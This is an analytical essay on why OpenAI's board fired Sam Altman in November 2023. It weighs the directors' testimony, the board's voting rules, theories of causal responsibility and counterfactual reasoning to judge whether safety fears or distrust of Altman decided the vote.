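The last row describes a director who fears the consequences of a botched dismissal. If the staff moved to a company with no duty to humanity, the harm from dismissal might also be ten times worse, and she would keep the chief executive. Beliefs about AI favour removal only if they raise L by a larger factor than they raise C. OpenAI faced this danger, since Microsoft had offered Altman a laboratory and most of the staff were threatening to follow him there.

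The model also leaves out the successor. If L were a million, even an honest executive with a p of 0.01 would carry an expected loss of 10,000, and the director would have to dismiss everyone who held the job. A better version uses the difference in p between the chief executive and his successor. If p is 0.1 for him and 0.01 for the successor, the gain from replacing him is 0.09 × 1,000 = 90, and she still removes him. If the successor's p is 0.08, the gain is only 20, and she keeps him. A director who fears a catastrophe should therefore think hard about who comes next. On 17 November 2023 the board had an interim chief executive but no permanent one, so the directors could have made this comparison only roughly.

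### Why neither cause has a percentage share

If trust and safety both played a part in the firing and their effects multiply, as they do in the model, there is no way to say how much each contributed.

For an honest executive at an ordinary company, p might be 0.01 and L 100, giving an expected loss of 1. For a distrusted executive at a company whose product might be catastrophic, p might be 0.1 and L 1,000, giving an expected loss of 100. The difference is 99. If we raise p first, the loss goes from 1 to 10, and raising L then takes it to 100, so distrust seems to account for 9 of the 99 points and the stakes for the other 90. If we raise L first, the stakes seem to account for 9 and distrust for 90. Both calculations are correct, and nothing about the case favours either order.

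The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Lewontin was objecting to the idea that a certain number of inches of a man's height come from his genes and the rest from his environment.

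Logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, would give a way to divide the credit, but the shares would depend on which ordinary company is used for comparison. In the example, p and L each rise tenfold, so each would get half the credit. If the ordinary company were instead a furniture shop with an L of 10, L would rise a hundredfold and get two-thirds of the credit, although nothing about the distrusted executive or his board would have changed.

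It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each factor than to assign each a share of the cause. Shares suit decisions made by adding up separate complaints, so saying the firing was "mostly" about trust assumes that the directors counted complaints about honesty and safety separately and acted when the total was high enough. In the model, with C at 30, removing either the distrust or the high stakes lowers the expected loss from 100 to 10 and saves the chief executive's job, so both are but-for causes.

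### What the directors said about the stakes

The most direct evidence that someone on the board reasoned in this way is a remark by Sutskever, who told another director in the autumn of 2023 that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The phrase, which comes from nuclear weapons, connects distrust of a person with the size of what he controls. Farrow and Marantz, who report the remark, add that Sutskever's doubts about Altman grew as he became convinced that OpenAI was close to building AGI. This is what one would expect if L rose over time. They also quote him as concluding that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

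This should not be given too much weight, because Sutskever may have meant that Altman should not have so much power, rather than that he misled the board. Even an entirely candid person could be the wrong one to control AGI. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and compared the choice to choosing between politicians. Although he said this after the firing, it fits a worry about Altman's character more than one about what he told the board.

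The timing also suggests that Sutskever's beliefs about AI may have made him more determined to remove Altman without having given him the idea. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. A former employee told Farrow and Marantz that Sutskever was becoming much more worried about safety around the time in 2023 when OpenAI set up its superalignment team, which was meant to keep very capable AI under control. His wish to remove Altman therefore seems to have come before his strongest fears. Reuters reported that he said at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", a complaint that could apply to any ambitious project, not just AI.

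McCauley's sworn testimony comes closer to showing how beliefs about AI risk could make candor matter more. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the court that when she joined the board in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed "to resist pressure from investors", and that this structure needed the leadership to keep the board informed. By 2023, there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". On this account, the board depended on its chief executive for information just as the potential loss from being misinformed was about to grow.

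She was speaking long after the event and had a decision to defend, but she had taken a similar position at the time. After Jan Leike complained in 2023 that safety came third at OpenAI, she urged the other directors to scrutinise the company more closely. A board cannot do that well if it doubts what the chief executive tells it. Farrow and Marantz write that she and Toner had come to believe that Altman's job entrusted him with the future of humanity and that he could not be trusted. That is the background-cause claim, but in the reporters' words.

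### Could the company's destruction fit the mission?

On the day the board announced the firing, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, as Sutskever recalled in his deposition. Toner disputed the second claim, replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Many people took her reply as proof of fanaticism, but OpenAI's charter supported her, since it committed the company to helping a rival in some circumstances. Those circumstances had not arisen, and nobody has reported that the directors thought they had.

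The remark is good evidence that she was more willing to accept harm to the company than an ordinary director would be. It is weaker evidence that this affected her vote, because she made it a day later, while the executives were pressing her to reverse the decision. The directors also behaved as if the company's collapse would matter. Toner later described the choice as reversing the firing or watching the company fall apart, and the board reversed it within days.

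Sutskever's case shows that directors with the same duty could put very different values on C. Asked whether destroying OpenAI would have been consistent with the mission, he said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but that at that point the answer was "definitely" no. Before the vote, he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Within days most of them were threatening to leave, and he came to think OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

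In the model, this is a director with an expected loss of 100 who voted for removal because he thought C was 30, then found out it was 200. He could switch sides and still hold the same view of Altman's honesty. His low estimate of C came from misjudging how the staff would react, not from thinking OpenAI was expendable.

The board discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing. If the directors were willing to let a rival take over, they may have thought Anthropic could carry on the mission. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. He thought Toner had supported a merger more than the other directors and that none had been unsupportive, but he did not definitely remember anyone advocating one.

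Toner disputed this when the transcript came out in 2025. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. The same article claims that he had identified her as suggesting it, but in the transcript he said he did not know which side had approached the other. Sutskever's account, unlike Toner's, was under oath, but he was reporting an impression of other people's attitudes two years later, while she was describing her own actions.

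They do not dispute that the call took place, and Sutskever confirmed the talks again at the trial. But even if his recollection is right in every detail, it is weak evidence of why the directors had voted to fire Altman two days earlier. By the time of the call, the company had no settled leader and its executives were predicting its collapse, so even a board with no views about AI might have listened to a rival's offer.

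### The "effective altruist coup"

Altman's allies interpreted the same facts differently. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who advised Altman after the firing, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. Reid Hoffman, the investor and former OpenAI director, told Satya Nadella that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

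OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, gave the most complete version of this argument in her questions to Sutskever. She traced Toner's links to Anthropic's founders through Open Philanthropy and asked about the paper that praised Anthropic. Later she asked about the merger proposal, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. On this reading, the directors' beliefs about AI were the motive for the firing rather than just a background cause, and the complaints about candor were a pretext.

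The suspicion that ideology drove the firing is reasonable, and the board's secrecy encouraged it. The directors had met without Altman, given him no chance to reply and refused to explain themselves to the staff. Hoffman told Farrow and Marantz that he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. Anyone who assumed that only crime or ideology could explain the firing would then conclude that it was ideology.

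But the board had given another reason, and the people who supplied the evidence for it do not fit this story. Sutskever, who brought the complaints to the independent directors, had sided with Altman over Toner's paper and opposed the merger. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, whom the directors then put in charge. When she would not continue, they chose Emmett Shear, who said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Directors planning to hand the company to Anthropic would probably have chosen other people.

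Shivon Zilis, a director who had nothing to do with the vote, also shared one of the main complaints. She testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised, according to Hayden Field, who covered the trial. Zilis is close to Musk, and some of her answers in court differed from those in her deposition, so her testimony calls for caution. But she texted Altman her support after he was fired, which is hard to reconcile with a plot against him that included her.

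A weaker version of the coup reading is consistent with these points. Perhaps the directors sincerely believed that Altman was not candid, and their shared fears about AI made them treat this as intolerable when other people would have let it pass. People who hold this view agree with the directors' defenders that fears about AI were a background cause of the firing, but disagree about whether the directors were right to weigh the stakes as they did.

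### Misconduct that no company should tolerate

The strongest objection to the background-cause claim comes from people who think Altman deserved to be fired. They argue that if he lied to the board and turned his executives against one another, a kitchen appliance company should have fired him too, so the directors' beliefs about AI were irrelevant. Farrow and Marantz write that his accusers allege deception that was "untenable for any executive" and also dangerous in the leader of such a powerful technology. In the model, the charge that his deception was untenable for any executive puts p above 30 percent. If that charge is true, the added danger from the technology does not change the vote.

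Much of the testimony fits this objection. Murati said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That complaint does not depend on what the company makes, and neither do most of the charges in Sutskever's memo or the reasons Toner listed.

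It is less clear whether the charges, most of them minor on their own, were serious enough to justify firing him. Murati had seen more of Altman's conduct firsthand than the independent directors had, and she believed what she told Sutskever. Yet she soon wanted him back, Robertson and Lopatto report, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process people could trust. She also said that the problems with him persisted after his return. So at least one well-informed colleague thought the misconduct was bad, but not so bad that he had to go whatever the consequences.

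Toner and McCauley's delay seems to count against the background-cause claim. They had known since about December 2022 that Altman had given the board inaccurate or incomplete information about safety reviews. If they thought the stakes were so high that even a small chance of being misled was unacceptable, it is odd that they did not act sooner. Those incidents may have worried them only moderately until two senior executives confirmed the pattern. Or, like Sutskever, they may have seen no way to win a vote until several directors had left, in which case the delay is a poor guide to how high they thought the stakes were.

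When Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. If he is right, the true value of p was low and the directors overestimated it. High stakes make this mistake more likely to get someone fired. A director who acts when her estimate of p reaches 3 percent will sometimes remove an executive who would almost certainly have done no harm, and a few misunderstandings might be enough to raise that estimate from 1 percent to 4. She therefore has more reason than other directors to check the evidence before she votes, but Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to any of the colleagues he named in his memo.

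## Whose reasons count when four directors vote?

Four directors voted to remove Sam Altman, and each may have had different reasons. Anyone who says that safety concerns moved the board has to say which directors they moved, and whether moving one or two would have been enough to cause the firing. The answer depends on each director's stated reasons and on how many votes the removal needed.

### What each director has said

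| Director | Reasons given | Objection to a product or process | Belief that AI could do catastrophic harm | Duty to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Altman lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another (2023 memo, 2025 deposition, 2026 trial). | One episode in the memo, which he presented as a lie about a safety review. | Not in the memo. The New Yorker reported his remark about Altman's "finger on the button". | Weak. He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". |
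| Tasha McCauley | Lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior leaders and six incidents (deposition). | Yes, in four of the six incidents. | Indirect. She said that the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. | Yes. She doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the company. |
| Helen Toner | Dishonesty, resistance to oversight, poor management and manipulation of the board (2023 statement, 2024 interview, deposition). | Yes. She complained of inaccurate information about safety processes. | Not among her stated reasons. | Yes. She said that supervising the company was the board's role. |
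| Adam D'Angelo | None of his own in the testimony or press accounts. He joined in the board's statements. | Nothing on record. | Nothing on record. | Only in the board's statements. |

McCauley has gone furthest in naming safety among her reasons. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a passage of her deposition in which she agreed that each of six incidents named by a lawyer had contributed to the firing. Three were the alleged false statements and omissions about safety reviews for the GPT-4 features, the test in India and GPT-4 Turbo. A fourth was the board's failure to add an expert on AI safety. The other two were the unannounced launch of ChatGPT and the remark about Toner that Altman had allegedly attributed to McCauley.

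Under Justice Brennan's test in the Hopkins case, this is good evidence that an objection to how OpenAI handled safety reviews was a motivating factor for McCauley. But the lawyer chose the incidents, and in five of the six McCauley complained that Altman had misreported or omitted something. The exception, the dispute about the safety expert, was partly a disagreement about the board's purpose. According to Heath, the candidates included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with more of a commercial start-up background.

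Some of Toner's complaints were unrelated to safety. She testified that the directors learned Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said he had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to former congressman Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner objected, and Altman dropped the idea. These incidents might have alarmed a director of any nonprofit.

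There is very little evidence about D'Angelo's reasons. Heath names seven people whose depositions the court had unsealed, and D'Angelo is not among them, though the list may be incomplete. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from Toner. She thought he became a more engaged director after OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in summer 2022, because the technology seemed to be advancing. If she is right, his opinion of AI affected how closely he watched the company, but he could have been watching because he thought the technology was valuable, dangerous, or both.

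D'Angelo also had possible motives unrelated to safety. His company, Quora, had a chatbot service called Poe. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Greg Brockman testified to supporting D'Angelo's removal from the board, or at least his exclusion from some of its business, because Poe competed with ChatGPT. Toner testified that Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo step down over this conflict of interest. She replied that the conflict did not meet the standard they had agreed on, which covered companies training their own advanced models; Poe used other companies' models.

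Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and later learned that Altman had never tried to solve the problem he had described. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove an active director. D'Angelo might have resented this or distrusted Altman because of it, but nobody has reported that it decided his vote to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo later negotiated Altman's return and stayed on the board.

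Remarks about what the directors thought as a group do not fill this gap. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged on the night of 19 November. Murati told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and that they did not want his "hand on agi". This is valuable evidence because she wrote it at the time and not for a court, and it is the closest thing on record to a statement that the whole board was thinking about the stakes. But she was summarising other people's views for a man she was trying to bring back, and one outspoken director could have given her that impression.

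### How many votes the removal needed

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, includes bylaws that took effect in January 2016. The bylaws also made the directors the organisation's "members", and only the members could remove a director. They could do so by written consent if enough of them signed to win a vote with everyone present, which means four signatures on a board of six.

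Dismissing a chief executive was a separate act. The board could remove any officer by a majority vote of the directors present, provided that more than half of the board attended. At a meeting of four directors, three votes were enough, so Altman could apparently have lost his job even if one of the four had voted no.

Under these rules, three directors probably could not have removed Altman. Every director was entitled to at least 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, and Altman and Brockman received none. Fan and Nguyen note in a law journal article that Brockman was not part of the meeting. If three directors had called a meeting with proper notice, Altman and Brockman would presumably have come, and three votes out of six would not have been enough. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing.

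The four could get round this by first acting as members and signing a document that removed Altman and Brockman as directors. They would then be the whole board, and could all sign a second document dismissing Altman as chief executive. Nobody has published a full account of the procedure they used, but Field reports that the four "unanimously signed" a document ending Altman's employment, which is consistent with this route.

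These bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but nine were serving at the start of 2023, so the members had probably amended them by then and could have changed the voting rules too. However, *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. That is consistent with the figure of four out of six. Firing the chief executive now requires two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors.

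All four votes were therefore necessary, because if one of the four had refused, only Altman and Brockman would have been left to persuade. So if a safety concern was necessary for one director's vote, it was necessary for the decision, even if the other three did not share it or know about it. Suppose McCauley would have voted to keep Altman if she had not minded how he treated safety reviews. Then, without that concern, the board would have kept him, at least that November.

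The same reasoning applies to every other motive. If Sutskever would have voted no had Altman not promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, that promotion was also a but-for cause of the firing. Because the votes were pivotal, safety could more easily have made a difference, but so could resentment and concern about the startup fund.

Safety concerns made no difference only if all four directors would have voted to remove Altman without them. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80 percent chance of doing so. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would have voted to remove him is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If they would all have voted the same way, it is 80 percent. The directors had discussed Altman among themselves for at least weeks, so the chance would probably be between those two figures.

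### Degrees of responsibility

A larger majority would have changed this. If the board had voted 6–0 to dismiss an executive who was not a director, removing any one vote would still have left a majority of five. The but-for test would then imply that no single director's vote made a difference, which is the same overdetermination problem as before.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to deal with it in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number of other things, N, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

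1 / (N + 1)

In a 6–0 vote, two directors would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining four votes became pivotal, so N is 2 and each director's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In the vote on Altman, each of the four votes was already pivotal, so N is 0 and each of the four directors has a degree of 1.

| Vote | Votes needed | Other votes that would have to change (N) | Each supporter's degree of responsibility |
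|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six sign a written consent | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Four directors meet and all vote yes | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5–1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6–0 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

These numbers measure how close each vote came to being decisive. They are not shares of the responsibility, since four directors with a degree of 1 each would have a total of 4.

The same formula works for reasons. If McCauley's concern about safety reviews was necessary for her vote, its degree of responsibility for the firing is 1. If she also had a separate complaint about Altman's honesty, and either would have been enough for her, the degree is 1/2, because the complaint would have to be removed before the safety concern became necessary. In the 6–0 vote, a concern necessary for one director's vote would have a degree of 1/3. The size of the majority therefore affects how much any one director's motive can matter.

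The calculation doesn't measure how strongly anyone felt. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what a person knew. A director who expects five others to vote with her can reasonably think her vote matters less than if she knew it would be the fourth of four.

### Agreeing on a decision but not on a reason

When a director's vote is pivotal, that director's reason can be necessary for the decision without being the board's reason. In the invented example below, each director thinks any one of three complaints would justify removing the chief executive.

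| Director | He lied to the board | He mistreated executives | He weakened safety reviews | Remove him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fourth | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

All four want him gone, but no single complaint has majority support. If they voted on each complaint separately and acted only on those that passed, they would keep him. Legal scholars call this kind of conflict the doctrinal paradox because it arises when several judges decide a case that depends on more than one question of law. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that, to stay consistent, a group can't always adopt the majority view on every question and must sometimes accept a conclusion that most of its members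 reject.

In the example, the directors did not agree that weakened safety reviews were the reason to remove him. But the board needed the fourth director's vote, so her objection to the weakened reviews was a but-for cause of his removal.

The directors who voted to remove Altman were less divided than this. Three of the four gave dishonesty as a reason under oath, and D'Angelo joined in the board's statement about candor. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Toner as saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior'". The "we" suggests the directors had agreed on a description, one loose enough to cover the different incidents that troubled each of them.

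There is less evidence that the four directors shared an objection to how OpenAI handled safety reviews. Toner and McCauley gave this reason, but Sutskever complained mainly of a lie, and D'Angelo has given no view. Two directors are not a majority of the four who voted or of the six-member board.

Duty to the mission has a better claim, because the board invoked it in a statement on Sunday 19 November. The four directors wrote that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", and that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company "in the manner it was mandated to do". But they issued the statement while they were fighting for control of the company, and Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name to it. By the next morning Sutskever had signed the employees' letter. A joint statement can show which reasons the directors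 were willing to defend together, but not which reason moved each of them.

### Why the vote came in November

The departures that Sutskever had been waiting for explain only part of the delay. A board of nine needs five votes for a majority. After Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left in March 2023, seven directors remained and four votes were enough. Hurd's departure later in the year reduced the board to six, but a majority was still four. The four directors who removed Altman in November could therefore have outvoted the others since the spring.

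The four directors probably did not yet agree on firing Altman in the spring. Sutskever had not taken his complaints to the independent directors, and they had not read his memo or heard everything Murati would later tell them. Hurd's departure may also have made the firing easier, since he might have warned Altman or argued for him.

The directors also had reason to think that their majority might not last. If Toner had left in October, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had the three votes needed on a board of five. But if one of Altman's allies had then taken her seat, they would have been one vote short. Even if Toner had stayed, adding two of his allies to the vacant seats would have left the four directors one short of the five votes needed on a board of eight. Directors who feared this had a reason to act soon, whatever they thought about AI. Nobody has testified that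 they made this calculation.

The vacancies were open partly because of the dispute over adding a safety expert, which was also one of McCauley's complaints. Toner testified that Altman was dragging his feet and had contributed significantly to the deadlock. If she is right, his reluctance to add a safety expert helped keep the board small enough for four people to remove him when they did. But a deadlock over any other kind of candidate would also have kept the seats empty, so this does not show that concern about safety prompted the vote.

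### The motives of the people who supplied the evidence

Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who had no vote. In US employment law, the motive of someone who does not make the decision can sometimes count.

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. Two supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, reviewed his file and fired him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the accusation behind the warning, but Buck did not ask the supervisor about it. Buck herself had shown no hostility to the military.

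In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employer is liable if a supervisor, motivated by unlawful hostility, does something intended to bring about a punishment such as dismissal, and that act is a proximate cause of the punishment. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. An independent investigation does not automatically protect the employer, but it can if the employer acts for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased conduct.

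Ten years later, in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the justices refused to apply the theory to legislators. Arizona had made it a crime for most people to collect other voters' early ballots. An appeals court found that many legislators had sincerely wanted to prevent fraud, but that a colleague with a discriminatory motive had used them by making far-fetched allegations. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, said that the theory depends on an employer's relationship with a supervisor who acts as its agent. He said that legislators are not the agents of whoever proposes a bill, that they have a duty to use their own judgement, and that it is insulting to call them "mere dupes or tools".

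OpenAI's directors had something in common with both Buck and the legislators. None of them worked for Sutskever or Murati, and each had a duty to judge independently. But they relied on accusations they had mostly not checked, much as Buck did. The 2016 bylaws protected directors who relied in good faith on information from the organisation's officers and employees.

Murati fits the Staub rule poorly. Staub's supervisors had authority over him, whereas Murati worked for Altman, and the justices left open whether a co-worker's motive would count. It is also unclear whether she meant her evidence to get him fired. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. But Field reports that Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter, and Toner testified that she had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the vote. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side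 would prevail and did not realise that her own choice would help decide it.

Even if Murati's motive counts, it gives little support to the safety explanation. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related". A document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the vote, supports her account. In it she complained to Altman about constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to reach $100 million in revenue by whatever means. She did raise the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but as an example of Altman undermining her.

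Sutskever meets the Staub test more easily, since he testified that he thought termination was appropriate when he sent the memo. He also voted, so his motives already count, and the rule would add only that they influenced the other three votes, for instance through his choice of screenshots. That influence was limited because, as Toner said, Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced concerns the board already had.

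Suppose Sutskever wrote the memo because he feared what Altman would do with AGI, and the other three directors voted for removal only because the memo convinced them that Altman was a liar. Sutskever's fear would then be a cause of their votes, in David Lewis's sense of a chain of dependence, but not a reason any of them acted on. *Staub* helps trace how the decision came about, but *Brnovich* is the better guide to the three independent directors' reasons, because they could believe Sutskever's evidence without sharing his motives.

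## Would a board without safety concerns have fired Altman?

All four votes were necessary, so if one director would have voted differently without safety concerns, Altman would have kept his job that November. Whether any of them would have done so is a counterfactual question, and some historians refuse to discuss such questions. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, quotes A. J. P. Taylor's opinion that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen".

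Fearon, a political scientist, thinks that anyone who explains a single event speculates, openly or not, about what would have happened without the supposed cause. Where experiments are impossible, he sees only two ways to test a causal claim. One is to imagine the same case without the supposed cause, and the other is to find similar real cases that lack it. We can imagine a board identical to OpenAI's except for its safety concerns, but nobody can observe how it would vote. Real boards have made decisions we can observe, but they may differ from OpenAI's in other ways that matter.

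Both methods are easy to abuse. The political scientist Jack Levy discusses the charge that counterfactual arguments are arbitrary and self-serving, and notes that political leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters they say the alternatives would have caused. In OpenAI's case, one side says that no normal board would have fired Altman and the other that any decent board would have, and each can choose a "normal" board that supports its view.

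### Rules for imagining a different board

In a 1906 essay, the German sociologist Max Weber defended counterfactuals against the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought them idle. Fearon quotes Weber's example of Bismarck's decision to go to war in 1866. Weber argued that we find out how much this decision mattered, among countless other factors, by asking what would have happened if Bismarck had decided otherwise. He also considered two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848. If almost any incident would have started a revolution in the city at that time, the shots mattered little. Judging whether that was so takes general knowledge of how people behave, and Weber called an outcome "objectively possible" if it was consistent with such knowledge.

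Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six rules for this kind of argument:

- State exactly what changes and what should follow from it.
- Use linking principles that are consistent with one another and with the change.
- Rewrite as few well-established facts as possible.
- Stay consistent with well-established theory.
- Stay consistent with well-established statistics.
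- Draw out implications that one can test against other facts.

In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found many of the proposed criteria for judging counterfactuals too restrictive. He also argued that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence.

The first rule is harder to follow than it looks. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, a commentary on the six rules, asks what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread. He advises imagining that the oatmeal is simply missing, without asking how that most likely came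 about. Similarly, to learn what Helen Toner's fears about AI contributed to her vote, we have to imagine her still on the board but without those fears.

The second rule matters most here. Fearon borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea that a change must be "cotenable" with the facts that support the conclusion, meaning that those facts could still have held if the change had happened. One theory attributes the First World War to a widespread belief in 1914 that attackers had the advantage. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that leaders who thought defenders had the advantage would have faced a different strategic problem, which might also have led to war. So we cannot remove the belief and assume that the rest of 1914 would have stayed the same. Fearon expects small changes, such as a single policy decision, to pass this test more easily than large ones.

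Imagining a board without safety concerns changes a lot, because the directors' beliefs about AI may have affected what they knew as well as how they judged it. In December 2022 Toner asked for the documents on GPT-4's safety approvals and found that they did not match what Altman had told the board. A director with no interest in AI risk might never have asked for them.

We can hold the evidence fixed and ask how differently the directors would have judged it, or we can let the evidence change too and ask about the whole effect of their beliefs. Virmajoki thinks both questions can be interesting as long as we specify which one we are asking. The versions below start from fixed evidence, and in each, "fired" means that the board removed Altman by the end of 2023.

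| Version | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of catastrophe | The four directors think of AI as an important but ordinary technology. | Their duty to the mission, their seats, and what they knew about Altman |
| Duty to shareholders | The four directors owe loyalty to investors. | Their beliefs about AI and what they knew about Altman |
| Candid chief executive | Altman tells the board and his executives the truth, unprompted. | The directors, their beliefs and duty, and Altman's plans for the company |
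| Ordinary venture-backed board | Founders and investors hold most of the seats, and there is no charter. | Altman's conduct and the company's success |

### The same directors without fear of catastrophe

If the four directors had seen AI in 2023 as roughly like aviation or medicine, able to kill its users but not everyone, they would still have had Ilya Sutskever's memo and a duty to ensure that AI's benefits reached all of humanity.

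A board without safety concerns would still have had many of the same complaints. Altman would still have launched ChatGPT without telling the directors, and owned the startup fund while serving as a director with no financial interest. McCauley would still have believed that he had put words in her mouth. The directors had also reportedly been alarmed to learn that, when Altman became chief executive, he had privately agreed to resign if Sutskever and Greg Brockman both asked him to. Brockman has called the agreement informal and said that it was Altman's own idea. Directors could object to discovering that a chief executive had made such a deal with two colleagues even at an organization with no safety concerns, such as a museum.

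David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that failing to give the board complete and reliable information would be unacceptable in itself, apart from any safety issue, Piedmont Exedra reports. Musk's side was paying him, and he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove, but his point applies to any nonprofit, whatever it makes.

Sutskever would probably still have voted for removal. He had wanted it for at least a year, and his fears about AI seem to have become acute only later. McCauley's vote is harder to judge, because four of the six incidents she accepted as reasons were about safety reviews or safety expertise. If she had not feared a catastrophe, she might have seen an unapproved feature as an administrative lapse. She would still have known that Altman had misinformed the board about it, and that might have been enough for her to vote for removal. Nobody can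 say what D'Angelo would have done, because nobody has reported why he voted for removal.

Directors who were less afraid might also have been more willing to try a warning. A call after the firing hints at how Altman might have responded to one. The directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call recall him saying that he could not change his personality. One director took this to mean that he would keep lying. Altman does not remember the exchange and has suggested he meant that he tries to be a unifying force. If he had answered a warning in November the same way, the directors might have removed him a few months later for the same reasons.

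Given the same evidence, a board without safety concerns would have had a less urgent but largely unchanged case for firing Altman. All four directors would still have had to agree, so his removal by the end of the year seems less likely than it was with the actual board, though far from impossible. That is not enough to establish the same-decision defence.

The case against Altman is weaker if we assume that a board without safety concerns would also have seen different evidence. Toner might not have checked the approvals, and Jan Leike would have had little reason to complain about safety to directors who did not care about it. Most of Sutskever's memo would have been the same, since it was about how Altman treated his executives. But Sutskever might have been slower to confide in Toner and McCauley if he had not expected them to care about who would control AGI.

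### The same directors with shareholders to answer to

Directors with the same safety concerns but a duty to OpenAI's investors could still have fired Altman. The law would have given them much the same protection, and investors are also harmed when a chief executive misleads his board. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever's memo described a pattern that was reducing trust and productivity at the company, and shareholders would care about both. Sutskever also held a stake worth about $4 billion when he voted. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that on the day after the firing he was not worried about losing it.

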